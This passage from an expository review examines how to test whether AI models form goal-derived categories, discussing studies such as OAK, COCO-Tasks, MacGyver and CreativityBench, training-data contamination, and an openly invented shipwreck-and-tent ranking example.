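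The game Concept tests several abilities besides category formation. The guesser must work out what another person meant by a clue, know facts such as what the Eiffel Tower is made of, and give up a wrong hypothesis. Scoring requires the exact word, so a synonym counts as a failure. The guesser does something similar to forming an ad hoc category when combining the clues into a description, such as "metal building in France", and searching for something that fits. But the clue-giver has already chosen the properties, and in Gevers and Daelemans's study the clue-giver was always a person. The guesser also needs only one member, whereas someone packing for a trip needs many. The seven models date from September 2024 to August 2025, and none was a leading commercial model even then, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

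### Sorting the same photographs in different ways

Research on images has borrowed Barsalou's term more directly. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) begin *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* with his example of things to sell at a garage sale. They point out that an image-recognition program normally gives a photograph one interpretation, whatever the user needs it for. Their system, OAK, is meant to change its interpretation with the context.

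OAK builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists of numbers. CLIP cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. Wang and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and add a few extra inputs, called context tokens, alongside the patches:

f_c(x) = f([x, z_c])

Here x is the picture's patches, f is the frozen CLIP image model, z_c is the set of tokens for context c, and f_c is the resulting model for that context. The tokens are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Replacing one set with another changes which parts of the picture influence the result, without changing what CLIP has learned. Context plays a similar role in Hernández-Conde's account of stored concepts.

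Training adjusts the tokens to group pictures that look alike or have the same label. At the same time, it matches the groups to words, including names that a language model suggests for categories without labelled examples. OAK never receives the name of the context, such as "mood", and has to infer it from examples.

Wang and colleagues tested OAK on photographs of people, which others had labelled by action (such as drinking or reading), location and mood. In each context, OAK received 16 labelled pictures for each of half the categories and had to discover the other categories. The table compares OAK with CLIP, which used category names suggested by a language model, and with a method that groups pictures using only their appearance and the labels. The last column gives the percentage of pictures each method labelled correctly in all three contexts.

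| | Action | Location | Mood | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with suggested names | 65.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| Grouping only | 78.3 | 77.8 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| OAK | 86.9 | 85.9 | 78.4 | 70.3 |

The last column comes from only 127 pictures. OAK's 18-point lead over the grouping method is about three times the standard error, so OAK is very probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Results on smaller parts of the set vary widely. On the eight pictures whose action, location and mood all belonged to categories with labelled examples, OAK got none completely right, while each of the other two methods got six. On a second set, made up of computer-generated scenes that vary in texture, colour, shape and number of objects, OAK got all four right for 28.5% of the pictures, against 22.6% for grouping only.

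This is good evidence that a frozen model can support several ways of sorting the same pictures, but not that it can form an ad hoc category, because action, location and mood are attributes, not goals. Every photograph of a person has some location, and "residential area" and "store" are familiar kinds of place. The experiment did not require OAK to work out what a goal demands, as someone holding a garage sale must when deciding what they no longer need and what a stranger would pay for. The paper uses the garage sale only as an illustration.

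OAK also can't form a category on the spot. Unlike Barsalou's traveller, who needed no examples, it needs separate labelled pictures and training for each context. At 16 pictures for each of half the categories, that comes to 32 pictures for mood, 80 for location and 320 for action.

### Choosing an object in a picture for a task

A test called COCO-Tasks uses real goals. In *What Object Should I Use?* (2019), Sawatzky, Souri and colleagues used about 40,000 photographs of everyday scenes and wrote 14 tasks, such as serving wine, digging a hole, and stepping on something to reach the top of a shelf. Five people looked at each photograph for a task and marked the objects they would prefer to use, or none if nothing was suitable. A system has to find the objects that most of the five people chose.

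People chose objects from 30 of the 80 categories in the photographs for getting potatoes out of a fire, but from only six for serving wine, mostly wine glasses and cups. Their choices also depended on what else was in the picture, so a rule such as "tables are good to step on" can't predict them. People chose a table to step on in one scene but ignored a table in another because there was a chair, which is easier to move. In a third scene, which had two beds, they chose the one that looked lighter.

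Sawatzky and colleagues used average precision to measure how well several systems picked out the preferred objects. The score rises when a system finds those objects and falls when it marks others. They first told each system where every object was, so that they could test its choices separately from its ability to find objects. A system that found the most suitable category of object in the picture and chose all its members scored 38.6%. One that judged each object separately by its appearance scored 61.6%, and their own system, which also compares the objects with one another, scored 74.2%. When the systems had to find the objects themselves, the same three scored 14.1%, 28.8% and 32.6%.

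These results show that knowing an object's category is not enough to decide whether to use it. They are weaker evidence that comparing objects matters. The researchers added improvements one at a time, and most of the gain came from training on all the tasks together (3.1 points) and giving the system each object's category (7.2 points). Comparing the objects added 4.4 points when the system was given their locations and nothing when it had to find them, although later adjustments recovered some of the benefit.

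Agreement between the human annotators also needs careful interpretation. Two annotators agreed about whether to choose an object between 86% and 96% of the time, depending on the task, which Sawatzky and colleagues call very high. But most objects are unsuitable for most tasks, so people agree largely by rejecting the same things. For opening a bottle of beer, the annotators chose only about 6% of the objects in the relevant categories. Two people choosing 6% at random would agree about 89% of the time, and the reported figure was 92%. For serving wine, chance agreement would be about 68% and the reported figure was 96%, which is much more impressive. These chance figures are rough because they use the majority's choices to estimate how often each annotator chose an object.

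The 14 tasks were not ad hoc for the systems tested, because 3,600 training pictures for each task had already established the categories. *CoTDet* (2023), a later study of the same test, notes that the variety of tasks is limited. Its system first uses a language model to help describe the visual properties a task requires, then looks for objects that have them. This is closer to how Barsalou thought people use a goal, since the properties come before the members. *TaskCLIP* (2024) describes a test of whether a system can handle new tasks, in which ChatGPT supplied substitutes for the original tasks, such as serving a cocktail instead of wine. The same glasses suit both, so this tests a new wording more than a new goal. A test of ad hoc categorisation would need tasks that had no training pictures and whose best objects differed from those of the training tasks.

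### Solving problems with the wrong equipment

MacGyver, a set of 1,683 written problems, reverses the Unusual Uses Test by giving a need and a list of objects. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the problems and then make them harder by ruling out easy solutions and adding useless objects, and people checked the results. In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave, using things such as an iron, socks, a kettle, foil and a hairdryer. The guest can wrap the pizza in foil and iron it. About 82% of the solvable problems require using something for a purpose its makers did not intend.

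The other 22% of the whole set have no safe, workable solution. This is useful because a category made for a goal can be empty, and someone who always finds an answer is not testing candidates against the goal.

Tian and colleagues compared seven models with 252 people in Britain on 323 of the problems, and other people judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of all problems that people and three of the models answered correctly with a single attempt.

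| | Efficient solution | Less efficient solution | Correctly said impossible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.6 | 27.6 | 9.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.8 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 62.4 |
| Claude 2 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 16.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.6 | 24.0 | 5.6 | 41.2 |

People outperformed GPT-4 overall only because they did better on the impossible problems. GPT-4 produced workable solutions more often than people did (60.3% of problems against 55.2%), but it almost never recognised when a problem had no solution. Claude 2 did best on impossible problems partly because it was quick to call a problem impossible, and it was wrong about whether a solution existed in 26.7% of all cases.

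Tian and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and attributed 42% of the errors to using a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. Another 17% involved objects that were not on the list. When they told GPT-4 to consider what each object could do before answering, it gave efficient solutions 6.5 percentage points more often. Gjerde and colleagues later found a similar benefit when GPT-4o evaluated each object before choosing one.

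MacGyver requires a plan, so a model can fail by describing the steps badly even after it has thought of the right object. GPT-4 wrote the problems, which could have influenced its score in either direction. It may have written problems that suited what it knew, but the procedure also removed solutions that GPT-4 would have found easily. The models tested are from 2023. In 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere gave 100 of the problems to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and its solutions averaged 3.44 out of 5 for feasibility. Another model rated the solutions, so this average can't be compared with the percentages above.

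The same group made a much larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-5.2 to compile a database of about 4,000 household objects, their parts and properties, and 157,000 things one could do with them. From this they made 14,000 tasks, each with one correct answer, such as using the tip of a key to cut the tape on a box. The model gets a description of the situation and a list of objects with the properties of every part, and must name the object, the part and how to use it.

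| | Correct object (%) | Correct object and part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| Average of ten models | 51.5 | 19.1 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that creative tool use remains a major challenge, and that general reasoning ability does not guarantee it, because GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B. Both conclusions are open to doubt because GPT-5.2 compiled the database and generated the tasks, yet when it took the test it matched the expected object and part only 18% of the time. The intended uses may be hard to recover from the descriptions, but many tasks may also have other good answers that the scoring counts as wrong. For example, a person who cut the tape with the key's jagged edge instead of its tip would open the box but be marked wrong. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language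 model remove objects that would do the job better, but no people took the test, so there is no independent check.

Some patterns within the scores are more informative, because a flawed answer key would affect the compared tasks in much the same way. Models did better when the intended use was common in the database and worse when the list contained more objects. Surprisingly, they often did better when the extra objects had uses similar to the correct one. Qian and colleagues suggest that such objects hint at the relevant use. This is plausible, since Barsalou's students could often identify an ad hoc category from its members alone. A list of objects can therefore reveal part of the category that a model is supposed to work out from the goal. A test that uses pictures could have the same problem, since a photograph also shows several objects at once. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence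 in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) introduces such a test, MM-CreativityBench, in which a model must see for itself that a key has an edge that can cut.

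## What a test of on-demand categories must control for

Most of these tests leave a model some way to succeed without working out what a goal requires. It can recall a list it has read, rely on a familiar kind, or pick words that usually appear together. The experiments on people suggest five ways to rule this out:

- The goal should be one that people have rarely written about. Practice turns an ad hoc category into an established one for people, and training may do the same for a model.
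- The members should come from different kinds. If they are all fruits or all animals, knowing the kind does much of the work.
- Closeness to the ideal and word association should rank the items differently. Otherwise a model could get the right order from association alone.
- The situation should change so that the same items need a new order. People adjust their ranking, but a memorised one stays the same.
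- The model should have to choose or do something that depends on the category, because people form these categories in order to act.

### Goals that are already in the training text

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers appeared in the model's training data. The category "things to take from a burning house" is a poor choice for a test because it is likely to be contaminated. Barsalou used the example in 1983, and papers and textbooks have repeated it ever since, often with a list of members. For a model trained on those texts, the category may no longer be ad hoc, and a good answer can't show whether the model constructed the category or recalled it.

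Models do learn psychologists' materials. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall the questions in four widely used questionnaires, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

Changing the wording may not be enough, because a model can also learn the pattern behind an example. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) raises this problem for false-belief stories, which test whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. These stories are common in training text, so a model may have learned how they usually go. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early demonstration by Tomer Ullman. In the usual story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could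 see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to take this into account. Similarly, replacing "things to save from a fire" with "things to save from a flood" would be a weak change, because nearly the same list is right for both.

### Familiar items and altered versions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change familiar material to measure how much models depend on it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of good and bad acts from published experiments and changed a few words in each. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. People's average rating of this act fell from 2.60 to −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the items, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, and the four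 models' ratings moved by 0.42 to 1.25.

The correlation between the models' ratings and people's fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original acts to 0.46–0.64 on the altered ones. The drop makes the problem look worse than it is, because every original act had an average human rating below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model only had to tell good from bad to correlate almost perfectly. All but one of the altered acts fell between those values, where it is harder to get the order right. The models' ratings shifted only slightly, which is better evidence that the models responded to the old wording. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

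In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and altered versions with no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

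| | Familiar riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| 100 people | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The researchers checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each familiar riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. Memorisation can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

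None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, so the riddle results show only how they answer without one. Reasoning probably helps. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new variants of Ullman's altered stories, since models might have read the published ones. Claude earned 71% of the available points with its reasoning mode on and 50% with it off. Every model tested still failed one type of story completely.

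A test of ad hoc categories should avoid the term and any mention of psychology, because naming an experiment can change how a model responds. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) altered Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often go along with a group's obviously wrong judgement of the length of a line. Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who valued harmony, but 4% of the time when strings of symbols replaced the lines. For gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 97% and 86%, so models differ greatly in how much they depend on the original version. Without the personality description, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of the original trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it did not.

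The newest models may depend less on familiar material, at least in long tasks. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), researchers kept the instructions for simulated laboratory problems word for word but changed the true state of the laboratory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached conclusions that fitted the new state in eight of ten cases and failed the other two. It also scored about the same on the nine tasks whose published source it could name (43.3) as on the 22 it did not recognise (43.2). This is better evidence about current models than the riddles are, but a laboratory gives a model fresh data to work from. A model listing things to save from a fire has only what it already knows, so its answers can depend more on recall.

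Researchers can test for memorisation by mixing an original passage with altered copies and asking a model to pick the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows why this test needs a control. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave the original the highest probability for 47.2% of published passages, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But it did the same for 47.2% of unpublished passages, so something about the originals made them easy to spot.

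Bose notes that nobody can verify that an item is absent from a model's training data. The best protection is to write new goals, keep them private until the test, and include some familiar goals for comparison. Hakimov and colleagues similarly made new Codenames boards. If a model does much better on familiar goals than on new ones, and people do not, memory is a likely explanation. *MemoReason* (2026) applies this method to questions about documents. Models' accuracy was up to 15.7% lower for invented facts than for real ones, although the reasoning steps were the same.

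### Association, context and missing facts

A model can also succeed on a new goal by choosing objects whose names are associated with the scene. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 models trained only to predict text and found that their predictions did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. The study varied how closely the words in each sentence were related, because a model can assign a high probability to a closely related word even when the event makes no sense. For ad hoc categories, researchers can rank the objects using static word vectors, like those Edinger and Goldstone tested, and keep only the sets where this ranking is clearly wrong for the goal.

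The change of situation is likely to be difficult for models too. *LECAT* reports that models of every size were less sensitive to context when their training text contained more plain statements such as "airplanes are fast". That is only a correlation, but the researchers also trained a small model on text they controlled. Repeating the plain statement made the model use the fact less flexibly, while training on a mixture that included exceptions and contexts made it use the fact more flexibly. These results suggest that the best-known facts about an object may be the hardest for a model to set aside.

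A model can also fail because it lacks a relevant fact. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked for this when they gave GPT models analogy problems in made-up alphabets. They first asked the models which letter came next in each alphabet. The models mostly answered correctly, so confusion about the alphabets doesn't fully explain their poor results on the analogies. A test about floating should likewise include separate questions about which of the objects float.

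### Six objects and two goals

Suppose a ship has sunk and the survivors need something to help them stay afloat. They have an empty 20-litre water can with a lid, a basketball, an oar, a sleeping bag, an iron pan and an anchor. Later, on a windy beach, they have the same six objects and need to weigh down a tent. Edinger and Goldstone used a basketball on a sinking ship as an example of an object whose usefulness a person has to work out at the time, since they may never have thought about whether it floats.

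The table shows an invented average ranking from a group of people, and the ranking a model might give if it used only each object's association with shipwrecks or tents. A rank of 1 is best.

| | Afloat: people | Afloat: association | Tent: people | Tent: association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water can | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Basketball | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Oar | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sleeping bag | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
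| Iron pan | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Anchor | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Spearman's formula measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between an object's two ranks and n is the number of objects, the score is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). For six objects this is 1 − Σd²/35, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the shipwreck, the association model's rank differences are 2, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 5, and their squares add up to 46, so its score is 1 − 46/35 = −0.31.

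A model can also ignore the goal and give the same order both times. It might repeat its answer for the shipwreck or give a compromise, such as water can, oar, anchor, basketball, pan, sleeping bag. To detect this, researchers can also score each answer against people's order for the other goal and subtract this second score from the first. The last column of the next table shows this difference, averaged over the two goals.

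| Model | Afloat | Tent | Average | Right goal minus other goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people's average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Uses word association | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| Repeats its shipwreck order | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gives the best compromise | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

The compromise order still scores 0.49 even though it ignores the goal, partly because the water can is useful in both situations. The last column shows this failure, since any model that gives the same order for both goals scores exactly zero there. One pair of goals is far too few, because the scores of random orders of six objects have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Researchers would need about 20 pairs to reduce the error of the average to about 0.07. A real test should also use rarer goals, because shipwrecks are common in fiction.

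A ranking is still only a verbal answer, and a model's answers may not match what it does in a task. *EnactToM* (2026) reports that several models scored much higher on questions about what others knew than on tasks that depended on this knowledge. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) found that most of the models it covers were inconsistent between judging whether diverting a runaway trolley is permissible and deciding whether to do it. Some of these mismatches are not inconsistencies, since a person can think an act permissible and still not do it, but other models diverted the trolley after calling it wrong.

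The water can is a simple test of whether a model can use an object correctly as well as choose it. The can has to be empty and closed to keep someone afloat, and full to hold down a tent. A model that chooses the can for both goals but uses it the same way each time fails at least one of them.

### How well people agree

People would not score 1.00. In Barsalou's 1983 experiment, two people's rankings of the members of an ad hoc category correlated at only 0.54. A typical person's ranking should therefore correlate with the average ranking of a very large group at about √0.54, or 0.73. A model that always gave the group's average order would score 1.00 against that average and 0.73 against a typical person. It would agree with people better than they agree with one another, so a very high score does not show that a model thinks like a person.

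To compare a model with people fairly, a test should have new people rank the same objects and score each person's ranking against the average of the others' rankings. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports model results next to a human baseline of this general kind. For sarcasm and slang, correlations between models and people were 0.55 to 0.75, which might have looked good without the baseline, but people's agreement with each other was consistently higher.

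A model's score would count as human-like if it were at least as high as a typical person's on both measures over many new goals. By Barsalou's figure, a typical person scores about 0.73 against the average for the right goal. On the shipwreck and tent pair, that person should score about 1.0 (0.73 × 1.37) higher for the right goal than for the other. The compromise order scores 0.49 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

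These thresholds depend on the objects, so researchers have to measure them for their own lists rather than take them from an earlier study. The 0.54 comes from lists made up only of category members, whereas the shipwreck list includes a pan and an anchor, which sink. When Barsalou mixed members with obvious non-members in another experiment, agreement rose to 0.87, which would put a typical person at about 0.93. A model could then score 0.8, which looks high, and still do worse than almost everyone.

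### Whether the process matters

A model could reach these scores through a different process from the one people use. Fascendini and colleagues cite an argument by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that a correct answer shows that a system can produce it but reveals little about how. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* also examines how models solve false-belief stories, and concludes that they rely partly on a general mechanism for detecting that two things differ. On the standard view, people have a system specifically for reasoning about minds.

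This objection rules out using rankings to explain how people form categories, because a ranking of six objects doesn't show how anyone got from the goal to the properties that matter. But people don't use a single process that a model could match, since Anthony's students remembered occasions for some categories and relied on kinds and properties for others. A model that retrieves a familiar category from memory is doing something people also do, though it isn't constructing a category.

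Someone who only wants to know whether a model can find the right object does not need to settle this. De Haan and colleagues take that position. Following Alan Turing, they treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it, though they add that a lack of understanding can still show up in a model's answers. This position is good as long as the test covers a wide range of goals. A shortcut that works for shipwrecks and tents will fail for some other goal, which a narrow test may never include.

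For the same practical purpose, physical tests are a better measure than similarity to people. Researchers can weigh the objects, or put them in a pool, and score the model against the result. A full 20-litre can weighs about 21 kg, more than many small anchors. A model that ranked it above the anchor for holding down the tent would lose points for disagreeing with the invented group, although it might be right.

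Passing the test would show that an AI agent can work out which properties matter to an unfamiliar goal when it is given the goal and a list of objects. In real situations it would also have to find the objects itself and keep checking its ideas. Qian and colleagues found that models in interactive versions of their tool tasks tended to commit too early to a wrong hypothesis. The agent would also have to weigh goals that nobody had mentioned, because it could pass every part of the test and still pour away the survivors' only drinking water to use the can as a float.
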